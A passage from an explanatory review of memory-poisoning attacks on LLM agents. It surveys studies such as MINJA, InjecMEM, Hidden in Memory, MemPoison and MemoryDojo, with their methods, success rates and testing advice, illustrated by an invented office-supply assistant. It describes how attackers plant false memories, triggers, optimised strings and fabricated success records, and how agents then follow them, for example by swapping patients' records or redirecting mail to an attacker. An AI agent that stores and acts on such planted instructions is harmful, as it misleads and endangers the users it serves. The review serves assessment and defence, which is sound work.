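The final-outcome figure probably includes failures that the attack didn't cause. If the harm happened only after complete retrieval and the intended action, the rate would be about 0.81 × 0.59, or 48%, yet the paper reports 62.6%. Partial retrieval may explain some of the gap, but ordinary mistakes probably explain more of it, at least for the question-answering agent, where any wrong answer counts as a successful attack. That agent answered between 33% and 53% of questions wrong with no attack. BadChain, an older attack that Chen and colleagues ran for comparison, achieved complete retrieval in only 2.8% of trials in one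 setting but still scored 44.4% on the final outcome. An assessor who repeats such a test should also put the same triggered questions to an agent with no planted records in its memory, and report the difference.

Some of the assumptions matter less than they first appear to. Triggers found with one embedder also worked with others, including an OpenAI embedder that the researchers could only query from outside. With a single planted record, retrieval still averaged 62.0%. Checking the store for false statements wouldn't necessarily reveal the attack, because for the driving agent, Chen and colleagues took genuine records in which stopping was the correct action and added only the trigger.

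The trigger is harder to arrange, because someone has to get it into the victim's request. People rarely type an attacker's phrase by accident, and a system may reword requests before it searches the memory store. When Chen and colleagues had a model rephrase each request, the rate at which the attack achieved its final outcome on EHRAgent dropped from between 54% and 69% to 17.0%. The other two agents remained vulnerable, with rates of 50.0% and 62.0%.

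### MINJA: an attacker who only asks questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs neither write access nor a trigger. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends queries and reads the answers. But the attack assumes that all users of the agent share one memory store.

The attacker wants the agent to respond to questions about one thing by reasoning about another, for example by answering questions about patient A from patient B's records. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a remark that leads the agent to connect A with B. The agent uses this connection as the first step of its reasoning and looks up B. The software then saves the question and the reasoning as a completed task.

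Next, the attacker repeats the question with less and less of the remark. Each time, the agent retrieves its own earlier record and imitates it, until the question alone produces the same misleading reasoning. The final record contains an ordinary question about A, similar to one a doctor would ask, and steps that lead to B. The agent wrote those steps, so a provenance log that listed only the author of each text would point to the agent. To trace the record to the attacker, the log would have to include the user whose session produced it.

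Getting the planted record saved was easy in these experiments. Two of the agents, EHRAgent and a question-answering agent built by Dong and colleagues, stored every completed task. The third, a shopping agent called RAP, stored only tasks whose result satisfied the user, but this gives little protection when the user is the attacker.

For each agent and dataset, the researchers tested nine pairs, such as two patients or two products. The attacker asked 10 to 15 questions per pair, randomly mixed with 30 to 50 unrelated questions from other users. The researchers then asked 10 to 30 new questions about the victim term. The table's results are from the current version of the paper.

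| Agent and data | Model | Injection success | Attack success | Change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, swapped patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 |
| EHRAgent, swapped medications | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0.0 |
| RAP, swapped products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% | −1.5 |
| RAP, swapped products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.7 |
| Question answering, altered answers | GPT-4 | 100.0% | 68.9% | −10.0 |
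| Question answering, altered answers | GPT-4o | 100.0% | 68.9% | −10.0 |
| Average | | 98.2% | 76.8% | |

Injection success is the share of the attacker's own questions for which the agent produced the misleading reasoning. Attack success is the same measure for the later questions. Attack success is lower and varies more, because the later questions resemble the planted records less closely than the attacker's questions resemble one another. With GPT-4, attack success ranged from 40% to 100% across the nine pairs of the question-answering agent, but each pair had only ten test questions.

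Neither rate measures harm directly. Dong and colleagues counted a success whenever the misleading reasoning appeared in the response, whether or not the agent completed the task. The RAP result is closest to Maria's case, because there the planted records sent shoppers to a different product from the one they were looking for. The stronger of the two models followed the planted examples more often, perhaps because it is better at learning from examples.

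Later papers can mislead when they quote these figures. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence, gives MINJA's injection rate of about 98% and AgentPoison's end-to-end rate of 62.6% in consecutive sentences, although the two rates measure different things. The closest comparison is between MINJA's 76.8% and AgentPoison's 62.6%, and even that is imperfect because the attackers have different powers.

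### When the store already holds genuine records

Most of MINJA's memory stores began empty, and EHRAgent's began with four records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeats the attack to test what happens when an agent has been in use for a while. The agent handled health records and was tested with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are also older and fairly small models. The attacker tried to redirect one patient's ID to another's, using 50 wordings of the misleading remark and two queries for each wording.

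When the store started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama. When it started with six genuine records, two of them about the victim patient, success fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

The attack seems to have failed at a different stage with each model. With GPT-4o-mini, the planted instruction reached the context in only 26.67% of trials, because genuine records about the same patient outranked it. With Llama, the reported injection rate stayed close to 100%, but the model never used the wrong ID. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues think it followed the pattern of the genuine examples instead. They use "injection success" sometimes for storage and sometimes for retrieval, so this explanation is less certain than the drop in the attack's success.

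Attack success rose significantly when the agent retrieved more records, but not when the attacker sent two more queries. With three, five and ten records retrieved, the attack succeeded 6%, 20% and 38% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, and 0%, 13.33% and 27.27% of the time against Llama. Retrieving more than three records allows planted records that rank fourth or lower to be included. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a wider study of such attacks, likewise found that the aggressive writing and retrieval policies that help agents with long tasks also give attackers more opportunities.

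Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a hospital with millions of records. Their experiment supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. It covers one pair of patients and one test question. The agent also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, whereas most of the agents discussed here use embeddings. Under edit distance, an extra remark makes a question look very different from the victim's. MINJA shortens the remark until it is gone, but in the re-test the attacker's queries apparently still contained part of it when the attack ended. The planted records were therefore easier to outrank than MINJA's final ones would have been.

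Dong and colleagues had also varied the number of genuine records, and their results were more favourable to the attacker. As the number of other users' questions rose from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% in the patient-swapping test, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% in the medication test, and it stayed near 98% in the shopping test. They suggest that questions about patients are short and look alike, so records about other patients are easily retrieved instead of the planted ones.

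The total size of a store is therefore a poor measure of its safety. A planted record competes only with genuine records that are about as close to the later question, and a hospital with a million records may have almost none about a patient who arrived yesterday. Maria's assistant would have the same weakness on envelopes if she had ordered printer paper a hundred times but never envelopes. An assessor can test for this by putting a harmless marked record into a copy of the real store and asking realistic questions about both common and rare subjects. The assessor should log the record's rank each time, because a record just below the cutoff would be retrieved if the operator raised the number of records retrieved.

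### How common shared memory is

MINJA also depends on one user's records reaching another user. Dong and colleagues describe shared memory as common in existing agent frameworks, because an agent needs many examples from varied tasks, and they cite several research systems. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues add that sharing is practical within a hospital, where doctors and nurses ask questions whose answers are useful to their colleagues.

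ChatGPT keeps saved memories by account, and Unit 42's travel assistant on Bedrock had a separate memory for each user, so a MINJA attack as described would not reach other users of either. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" as a way for users to share saved memories, but that setting concerns the training of later models and doesn't place one person's memories in another person's conversation.

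For agents with separate memories, Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over someone's account. That is possible, but such an attacker could usually do plenty of damage without MINJA. Their case is much stronger for agents whose memory is shared across a hospital, a company or a team of programmers. None of these papers reports how many deployed agents share memory this way. An assessor can check whether a particular agent does by saving a harmless, unusual record from one account and then asking a closely related question from another.

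Keeping memories separate doesn't stop planted records from arriving through web pages, emails or other software. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark covering ten agents, found that planted content corrupted answers more often when it came from a tool or another agent than from user input.

### InjecMEM: one interaction and a changing store

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), the newest of these attacks, requires only a single interaction, without MINJA's long series of questions or AgentPoison's write access. The attacker chooses a broad topic, such as health, and a fixed output that the agent should give when anyone asks about that topic.

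The planted text has two parts. The first is an anchor, made of words and subjects typical of the topic, which helps the retrieval system match the record to later questions. The second is a short string that Tian and colleagues tuned with an optimisation program to make the model give the chosen output. They tuned it across many contexts and positions because they could not know where the record would appear among the other retrieved texts.

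They tested it on two open-source memory systems, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Their three rates fit together exactly, since the joint rate is the first multiplied by the second:

| Memory system | Record retrieved | Chosen output, if retrieved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

Retrieval declined over time, which the averages don't show. On MemoryOS, the agent retrieved the planted record for 61.4% of first questions about the topic, but for 42.6% over the first ten and 35.4% over the first fifty. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of genuine interactions on the same topic, which matches the effect in the re-test of MINJA. An ordinary paragraph about the topic was retrieved almost as often as the anchor at first (58.1%), but only 8.8% of the time over fifty questions, so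 a test with only one follow-up question would miss most of the difference between them.

They also show that a model can retrieve an injected instruction without following it. Three older kinds of injected instruction, attached to the same anchor, reached the context about as often as InjecMEM's string or somewhat less often. None produced the chosen output, because the model didn't follow them among the other retrieved text.

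Tian and colleagues used a language model to write most of the stored conversations, but they repeated the test with real ones from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. With these, the joint rate for the first question after planting was 46.0% for health and 40.7% for finance, so using real conversations didn't obviously weaken the attack.

A bigger limitation is that the attacker needs the full weights of the model that will read the string in order to tune it. A string tuned on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still worked on a fine-tuned copy, but it never worked on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. Tuning on two sizes at once raised success after retrieval to 36.8% and 64.2% on those versions. A string tuned on Qwen and Mistral models failed completely on Llama. So a company that builds its agent on a popular open-weight model has more reason for concern than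 a user of ChatGPT, whose weights are secret.

Unlike AgentPoison's natural-sounding trigger, the string also looks like nonsense, which a filter could detect. But a filter for improbable wording that was strict enough to stop every planted record also rejected 71.8% of the genuine ones.

InjecMEM needs a store that keeps the original text, since a summary would probably destroy its finely tuned string. Tian and colleagues leave systems that rewrite the text for future work, but rewriting alone doesn't make a system safe. *MemPoison* (2026), an attack unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, targets stores that extract only selected facts, and had a success rate of up to 95%.

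InjecMEM still needs a shared store to affect other people when the attacker types the text directly. Tian and colleagues also describe a compromised tool that returns an email containing the planted text, which the agent then logs in the user's own memory. Repairing the tool would not remove the record. Yang and colleagues test this kind of entry in their November benchmark.

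## Measuring whether a planted memory survives and changes later behaviour

A planted note changes what an assistant does only if the system writes it to the store, keeps it there and retrieves it in a later session, and the model then acts on it. AgentPoison and MINJA mostly tested agents that stored whole records and never cleaned them up, so keeping the note was hardly an obstacle. In 2026 several groups measured more of these four steps, using newer models and memory systems that extract, summarize and merge what they store. Their results range from a few per cent to nearly 100%, largely because the figures refer to different steps.

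### The arithmetic of the chain

Suppose that Maria's assistant saves the false preference for Aldermoor with probability $w = 0.9$. Any later session retrieves the note with probability $r = 0.3$, and once the note is in the context, the assistant orders from Aldermoor without comparing prices with probability $a = 0.7$. These figures are invented, and for now nothing removes the note. The chance of a bad order in one later session is:

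$$w\,r\,a = 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \approx 0.19$$

Quoting the 90% or the 70% as "the attack success rate" would overstate the risk in that session by a factor of about four or five. Each figure is correct for its own link, but the later figures apply only to cases that got through the earlier links.

The note stays in the store, however, so it gets another chance in every session. Over ten sessions, the chance of at least one bad order is:

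$$w\left[1-(1-ra)^{10}\right] = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.79^{10}) \approx 0.81$$

The assistant writes the note only once, so $w$ stays outside the brackets and the result cannot exceed 90%, however many sessions follow. A test with a single later session would give a success rate of 19% for an attack that eventually works about four times in five. If the system's maintenance deleted half of all such notes before the first later session, both results would halve, to about 9% and 41%.

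The 81% assumes that sessions are independent, but they may not be. The note's wording doesn't change, so a note that matches Maria's requests poorly today will probably match them poorly next week. In the extreme case, where a note works either in every session or in none, ten sessions carry the same 19% risk as one. The store also fills with genuine records, which can push the note out of the results, as happened with InjecMEM. Maria might notice a strange order and delete the note. But a bad order can make the next one more likely, because the store then contains a real purchase from Aldermoor as well as the false preference. Only a test that runs many sessions in sequence can show which of these effects is strongest.

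### Six models and 700 documents

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) gives the most detailed figures for the separate links. The attacker controls a document, web page or code repository that the user gives to the assistant, but cannot see the model's weights, instructions or memory store.

The researchers wanted one reusable wording that would work for many documents and many false memories about the user. They had one language model propose wordings while another examined the failures and suggested causes. They chose the final wording by its results on assistants not used in the search. They could also rephrase the false memory to resemble requests the user was likely to make later.

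The test of the writing link used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court filings, patents and code. In 500 pairs the memory concerned conversation, such as a preference or belief, and in 200 it concerned an agent's actions, such as how it should use a tool. Each model read the documents in two setups. In one, the model saved memories itself with a tool. In the other, a separate memory manager watched the conversation and decided what to save. A write counted only if a judging model found that the saved note kept the attacker's meaning.

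To test what happens after a false memory is saved, the researchers mixed 400 of the false memories with harmless ones and started new sessions without the original document. They tested conversation memories in chats of three to six turns, and action memories in tasks in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Half of the requests in these sessions were related to the false memory. The researchers ran these tests separately from the test of whether models save false memories, with equal numbers for each model, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved so few action memories that its rates in the later tests would have been mostly noise.

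The last two columns of the table give the share of retrievals after which the model followed the false memory, for related requests only.

| Model | Conversation memories written (own tool / manager) | Action memories written (own tool / manager) | Conversation memories followed | Action memories followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 80.4% | 97.0% / 61.5% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 75.0% | 91.5% / 46.5% | 54% | 79% |
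| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 13.6% | 6.5% / 5.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 54.2% | 67.0% / 59.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% / 78.8% | 81.0% / 65.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% / 86.4% | 88.5% / 82.5% | 85% | 80% |

The paper's most striking figure, 99.8% on GPT-5.5, is the write rate for conversation memories that the model saved with its own tool. The model's write rate for action memories under a separate manager was less than half that. The abstract also reports that planted memories caused the intended action in 60–89% of cases, but this range covers only action memories that the system had already retrieved for a related request. The introduction wrongly presents the same range as a retrieval rate.

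The rate for one link can be far from the rate for the whole chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of the action memories it retrieved, but it saved only 6.5% of those planted. Multiplying these rates by its 94% retrieval rate gives just under 4%. When Pulipaka and colleagues measured the whole chain with related requests, the planted memory took effect in 41.0–73.9% of conversation cases and 3.0–66.0% of action cases, depending on the model. With unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 1% for conversation or 5% for actions.

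The later links all depend on subject too. The system retrieved at least 90% of planted memories for related requests. For unrelated ones, it retrieved 3–8% of conversation memories and 13–18% of action memories, and the models usually ignored the memories it retrieved. Neither set of requests matches what a real user does in a month. For a rough estimate, suppose one in ten of Maria's sessions concerns office supplies. With GPT-5.5's rates for action memories, a note already in the store would change what the assistant does in about 76% of those sessions, but in only about 9% of all her sessions.

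The write rates depend heavily on how the test is set up. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a configuration modelled on ChatGPT, but less in configurations modelled on Claude and Gemini, which present documents and memory tools differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected most action memories even in the more permissive configurations, so Pulipaka and colleagues suspect that its safety training plays a part. The strength of the attack matters too. An older method, which hides the false memory in an invented user review, got 79.0% of conversation memories into DeepSeek's store but only 4.2% into GPT-5.5's, so testing with that method alone would have made GPT-5.5 look safe.

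Commercial manipulation was one of the easiest goals to get written into memory, and stealing data was one of the harder ones. Maria's false note is commercial, so it is of a kind that was easier to plant.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on the public websites. The target memory appeared in 24 of 25 attempts with GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, 24 of 25 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 with Kimi. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in simulation, so these figures show that such attacks generally work on the real products too, not that Claude accepts 96% of all attack documents.

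The study's main gap is the second link. Each planted memory faced one new session, with no weeks of summarizing and tidying in between.

### Survival through summarizing, updating and forgetting

Two papers are called *MemPoison*. The May paper, subtitled *Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents*, presents an attack, and only this paper tests whether a planted memory survives. The July paper, subtitled *Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats and Structural Blind Spots in LLM Agents*, presents a benchmark.

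The May *MemPoison* paper targets systems such as Mem0, which store extracted facts instead of the original text. Extraction alone defeats some older attacks. An adapted version of AgentPoison achieved its final outcome on 43–72% of questions containing its trigger phrase when the store kept text word for word, but on at most 2% with Mem0. The extracting model sometimes dropped the trigger as meaningless, sometimes stored the trigger and the false claim as separate facts, and sometimes reworded the trigger so that later questions no longer matched it.

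The attack in the May paper avoids these failures by joining the trigger and the false claim in one meaningful statement and making the trigger look like a name, because models that rewrite text tend to keep names unchanged. With Mem0, it succeeded on 91–95% of triggered questions, although the attacker planted only one record among 2,000 harmless ones.

After planting the record, the researchers ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the system carried out one of three kinds of maintenance. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer followed the planted record when the question contained the trigger.

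| Maintenance | Attack success after 10 rounds | Attack success after 40 rounds | Accuracy on ordinary questions (10 → 40 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (summarizing and merging) | 96% | 92% | 93% → 81% |
| Updating old notes with new information | 96% | 95% | 94% → 92% |
| Forgetting less important notes | 95% | 90% | 94% → 86% |

Consolidation harmed the agent's ordinary answers more than it weakened the attack. The researchers attribute this harm to summaries that merge related details or add unsupported ones. The planted record resembled nothing else in the store, so the system was unlikely to merge it with other notes or overwrite it. An attacker can also present a record as important, which makes the system less likely to forget it.

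So an assessor can't assume that a planted note will disappear as the system reorganises its memory. The result is less informative about notes like Maria's, because every test question contained a phrase tuned to make the system retrieve the record. Maria's note has no such trigger, so the system would have to select it over other notes by its subject alone. Forty rounds is also a short time for an assistant that someone uses every day.

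### One model, two memory designs

*Hidden in Memory* compares models, while *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* uses one model, GPT-OSS-120B, in two agents with different memory designs. It first lists four write channels, or ways that content enters memory. In the first, text in the context contains an instruction to save something, and the model follows it. In the second, the developer gives the model a standing rule, such as to save anything relevant, and the model selects what to save. The third is the summary that a system makes when the context fills up or the session ends. In the fourth, the agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill.

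The paper traces the attacks to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of where a statement came from. Two are in the developer's prompts, where rules about what to save are vague and instructions for summarizing don't distinguish between sources. Five are in the software around the model. Nothing checks a note before it is stored, and text from every source shares one context. An attacker can also make a document long enough to force a summary while the hostile text is still in that context. Finally, the agent can save skills without inspection and later revise them in ways that build on a planted step.

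The benchmark has 3,240 test cases. Its "attack success rate" is only the share of cases in which the agent wrote the planted content. Its "retrieval success rate" is the share of written notes that changed the agent's behaviour in a follow-up session, so it measures retrieval and action together.

OpenClaw saved 34.3% of the planted content to memory, and 17.4% of those notes later changed its behaviour. For Hermes, another open-source agent, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives a combined rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the eightfold difference must come from the software around it.

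The researchers attribute the difference to how readily each agent saves and retrieves memories. Hermes has a looser rule about what to save, and it summarizes its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, a limit that a long document can easily exceed. It also copies its memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, so a planted note reaches the context without a search. OpenClaw looks in its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The gap was widest for false statements that looked like ordinary facts and contained no command to remember them, of which Hermes saved 64.5% and OpenClaw 8.3%.

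The attack that an agent saves to memory most often may not do the most harm. On OpenClaw, the agent saved instructions that waited for the user to say something like "yes", as in Rehberger's test of Gemini, in 67.9% of cases, but only 13.8% of those notes had an effect later. It saved direct commands to remember something in just 18.3% of cases, but 44.2% of those notes had an effect. Counting both steps, about 9% of the conditional instructions and 8% of the direct commands affected later behaviour.

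The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether others would react the same way. For email, chat and web pages, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, but real tools don't always include such a warning.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, reported higher figures with an attack they call GhostWriter. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation to someone whose assistant handles their inbox. In one example, the attacker writes that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends the attacker mail meant for the colleague. Torres and colleagues tried 16 such scenarios, five times each, on five memory agents with four models. Each agent began with memories from a simulated working week.

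The agents stored the planted content in about 98% of trials. Most of them save something from every interaction, so this rate is weak evidence that the emails were well crafted. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the text before saving it, sometimes lost the planted content. Retrieval averaged about 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but fell as low as 57% in some combinations with the other two models. Once retrieved, the planted memory changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. ExpeL was the most resistant, with its behaviour changing 28–63% of the time depending on the model. It stores accounts of past tasks, and Torres and colleagues think the model treated these as examples to consider, whereas other agents presented memories as facts.

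They also planted an ordinary prompt injection from an existing benchmark. The agents stored it about as often as they stored GhostWriter's emails, but it affected at most 16.7% of later sessions because it wasn't written to resemble the user's future requests. A test that measured only whether the agents stored the text would have rated the two attacks as about equally dangerous.

Torres and colleagues criticize an earlier paper on the same kind of attack, *Zombie Agents* (2026), which is unrelated to Radware's ZombieAgent. They say that its attack on agents with searchable memory works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, and that simply removing duplicates would stop it. They also note that its researchers tested the attack on an agent they had built themselves. If these criticisms are right, *Zombie Agents* shows what happens when a store is full of planted copies,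 but gives little idea of how often a real system would reach that state. GhostWriter's tests also favoured the attack. The later request in each scenario was one the attacker had aimed at, and two of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, were fairly old.

### A planted note over many tasks

Yang and colleagues come closest to testing the ten-session calculation. Their benchmark, MemoryDojo, runs an agent through sequences of ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. An attacker's text appears once, in the result of a tool call, and the agent then continues without further interference. The 93 sequences that stay within one field have 3 to 35 tasks, each in its own session. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna with attack text that the researchers had not yet optimized.

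| Memory system | Written | Retrieved, per later task | Acted on, if retrieved | Acted on, per later task | Acted on at least once in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

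The retrieval column covers all later tasks, including those in sequences where the system never wrote the attack. Multiplying it by the first column would therefore count the writing step twice. Mem0 wrote the attack in only 60.8% of sequences, so its 56.7% retrieval rate means that it retrieved the attack almost every time it had stored it.

Graphiti shows the opposite pattern. In one banking run, it stored the attack word for word in its record of the session, but its search returned only short facts about how things are related, which left out the attack. An assessor who inspected the store would have found the planted text and might have expected the agent to do much worse than it did.

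The last two columns let us check whether sessions are independent. With Letta, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 15.3% of later tasks. Every sequence has at least two later tasks, so if tasks were independent, about 28% of sequences or more would contain at least one such action. Only 16.7% did, so the harmful actions must have occurred repeatedly in a few sequences. With A-MEM they were spread more widely. Yang and colleagues don't test independence, and some of the clustering may come from the different attacker goals in the four fields. Still, the formula would have greatly overestimated how many of Letta's sequences the attack reached, and it doesn't measure how badly those sequences were affected.

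Yang and colleagues also found evidence of the opposite effect, in which planted text spreads. This can happen when the agent acts on the text and the memory system saves a record of that action, or when the system rewrites a harmless note to include the text. After they optimized the attack text for each memory system, copies or descendants of the original appeared in 63% of the A-MEM tasks with planted content in the context, up from 40%. They suggest that several matching notes can make the instruction look like an established practice. This is also relevant to the criticism of *Zombie Agents*, because the agent's own work can multiply a planted note without the attacker sending it hundreds of times. The new versions differ in wording, so a filter for exact duplicates would probably miss them.

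Optimizing the text raised the share of later tasks affected in all five systems, by 2 to 31 percentage points. Letta changed the most. It retrieved the attack only slightly more often, but the agent acted on it after 64.1% of retrievals, up from 23.6%. With Graphiti, the optimized attack worked in the first session in only 4.3% of runs but affected at least one later task in 30.1%.

In longer sequences that mixed the four fields, the attack weakened over time in every system except Letta, which keeps some notes in the context permanently. There it affected about 15% of tasks both at the start and after more than 30 sessions. The researchers also ran a test in which they filled each memory with around 50 sessions of harmless conversation before the attack. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and its agent never acted on the planted text, probably because the text was no longer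 saved in the permanent notes. Memora's agent acted on it in only 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45.2% of sequences. A company choosing between Letta and Memora could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it tested them with empty or filled memories.

### Checking that the note caused the behaviour

AgentPoison's final-outcome figures probably included failures that the attack didn't cause. The July *MemPoison* checks for this by rerunning each case without the planted records in what the agent retrieves. Its 1,227 cases cover ten models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5. The models answered correctly in 94.4% of cases without planted memory, but with planted memory and no defence, they gave the attacker's answer in 62.6% of cases on average. Removing the planted records corrected between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers, depending on the type of attack.

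The benchmark also includes attacks that use more than one record. Three notes might say that Maria's office has two suppliers, that one of them delivers faster, and that the faster one is Aldermoor. Each note looks harmless, and the attack works only if the system retrieves all of them together. Such attacks succeeded in 51.7% of cases, compared with 45.4% for a single false record and 76.7% for a record that matters only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report. In tests with filters on what the agents could save, 38.6% of the multi-record cases got past the filter but then failed because the agent did not retrieve every record. An assessor therefore needs to log the retrieval of each record separately for these attacks.

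### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree most about the last step, how often a model acts on a planted memory once it is retrieved. Pulipaka and colleagues report that models acted on 60–89% of retrieved action memories, while Yang and colleagues' first results are 14–24%. Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of later tasks. The higher figures are for requests chosen to be related to the planted memory, whereas MemoryDojo counts whatever task comes next. For unrelated requests, Pulipaka and colleagues found only 6–17%. Attack quality also matters, since optimized text raised Letta's rate to 64.1%, within the higher range. The studies also used different models, and none of them varied one factor at a time across all these set-ups.

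At the writing stage, the results depend on whether the model or separate software decides what to save. In the May *MemPoison* paper, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the planted record on 88% of triggered questions when separate memory software saved the records and Claude only answered. In Hermes, where Claude also chose what to save, the rate was 12%, because only 20% of the attempts got a record into the store. Claude still acted on more than half of the records that were saved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern in *Hidden in Memory*, rejecting nearly all action memories when it decided what to save but following 60% of those it retrieved. A company that adds an external memory manager to such a model may therefore lose much of the protection the model would have provided.

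Write rates also vary within the same agent software. Hermes wrote 67% of planted content to memory with GPT-OSS-120B. In the May paper's tests, where the attacker typed directly into the chat, Hermes wrote 100% with Qwen3-max, 83% with GPT-5.4 and 20% with Claude Opus 4.6. A published write rate for "Hermes" or "Claude" is therefore of little use in assessing a particular product unless the test used the same model, the same memory software and the same route into memory.

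## Inspecting the rules and skills that agents write from experience

The memory systems in these tests stored copies, summaries or extracted facts, so the planted claim usually remained in the store in some form. Other agents write a lesson or a reusable skill after a task, and later use this *distilled experience* instead of the original record. The lesson or skill may contain none of the attacker's words, but anyone with access to the store can still read it.

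### How a true record becomes a false rule

Distillation has three steps. The software first saves a record of the task, including the request, the agent's actions, the tool results and the outcome. A model then searches one or more records for what led to success or failure. Finally, it writes its conclusion as a general rule, which the system stores and retrieves for later tasks.

Agents record what they learn from experience in different forms. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), gives three well-known examples. Reflexion stores the agent's written criticism of its own attempts, ExpeL extracts rules from many tasks, and Voyager writes program functions that it can run again.

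In Maria's office, the three steps might look like this:

| Step | Invented text | What an inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Task record | Compared three suppliers for the March order. Aldermoor delivered fastest. | Nothing wrong, and the delivery log confirms it |
| Reflection | The order arrived on time because it went to Aldermoor. | A cause inferred from one order |
| Stored rule | Always choose Aldermoor for office supplies. | No date, no comparison and no conditions |

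The rule is false, although the record behind it is true and nobody wrote a false statement into the store. An inspector who sees only the rule might be suspicious of the word "always", but the rule could equally be Maria's own policy. A link back to the March record would show the inspector how little evidence supports the rule, but not why Aldermoor was fast. If the company had rushed Maria's first order to make a good impression, the inspector would find no hostile text at any step.

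A distilled rule is therefore harder to trace than a saved quotation but easier to inspect and correct than a weight update. A filter can match a quotation against known attacks, and an investigator can search for its source. A distilled rule does not keep the original wording, but a person can still read, test, edit or delete it, whereas a weight update leaves no text to read. Lin and colleagues likewise treat changes to text as reversible and say that developers cannot precisely roll back changes to weights.

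Losing the original wording can also help the attacker. *SkillJack* (2026) found that a detector was less likely to flag planted content after an agent had turned it into a skill, though the paper doesn't claim that this happens with every system. It also notes that deleting the source record may not delete the skill, because the agent stores the two separately.

### MemoryGraft and invented successes

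An earlier attack also exploited the way agents learn from success, but it didn't involve turning records into rules. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker puts invented records of successful tasks into an ordinary-looking document, such as the README file that explains a software project. The agent reads the file and saves the records. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves them without needing a trigger phrase and copies the unsafe procedure they contain.

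The unsafe procedure remains in the stored record, so an inspector who knows the field could recognise it. When other researchers re-ran the attack on mathematics questions, it changed 52.6% of later answers. After they added a language model that checked inputs and memories for harmful or illogical content, the attack changed 5.4%.

### Correct solutions that should stay exceptions

Those researchers were Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, and their own attack was designed to get past such a check. The name stands for Obsessive Experience Poisoning. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for everyone, and submits unusual problems for which an unusual method happens to be right. A suitable case meets two conditions:

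$$O(t_e, s_e) = \text{True}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\left[S(t, m_e)\right] < \epsilon$$

The first condition is that the solution $s_e$ to the unusual task $t_e$ is correct. The second is that the method behind it, $m_e$, rarely works on ordinary tasks $t$. $D$ is the usual mix of tasks, $S$ is 1 when the method works and 0 when it fails, and $\epsilon$ is a small limit. Ordering from Aldermoor without comparing prices would meet both conditions if it was right in March and wrong in most other months.

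Each case also describes a disaster that follows from using the ordinary method. In one, an agent books a trip to Miami without checking the weather, and a hurricane leaves the traveller stranded. After several such cases, the agent wrote a rule that it must check the forecast before booking any travel, and later applied it to a flight for an indoor meeting in Chicago. In a medical test, the agent's rule was to prioritize the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences. It then diagnosed dengue fever in a patient who had chikungunya, a less dangerous infection that better matched the joint pain.

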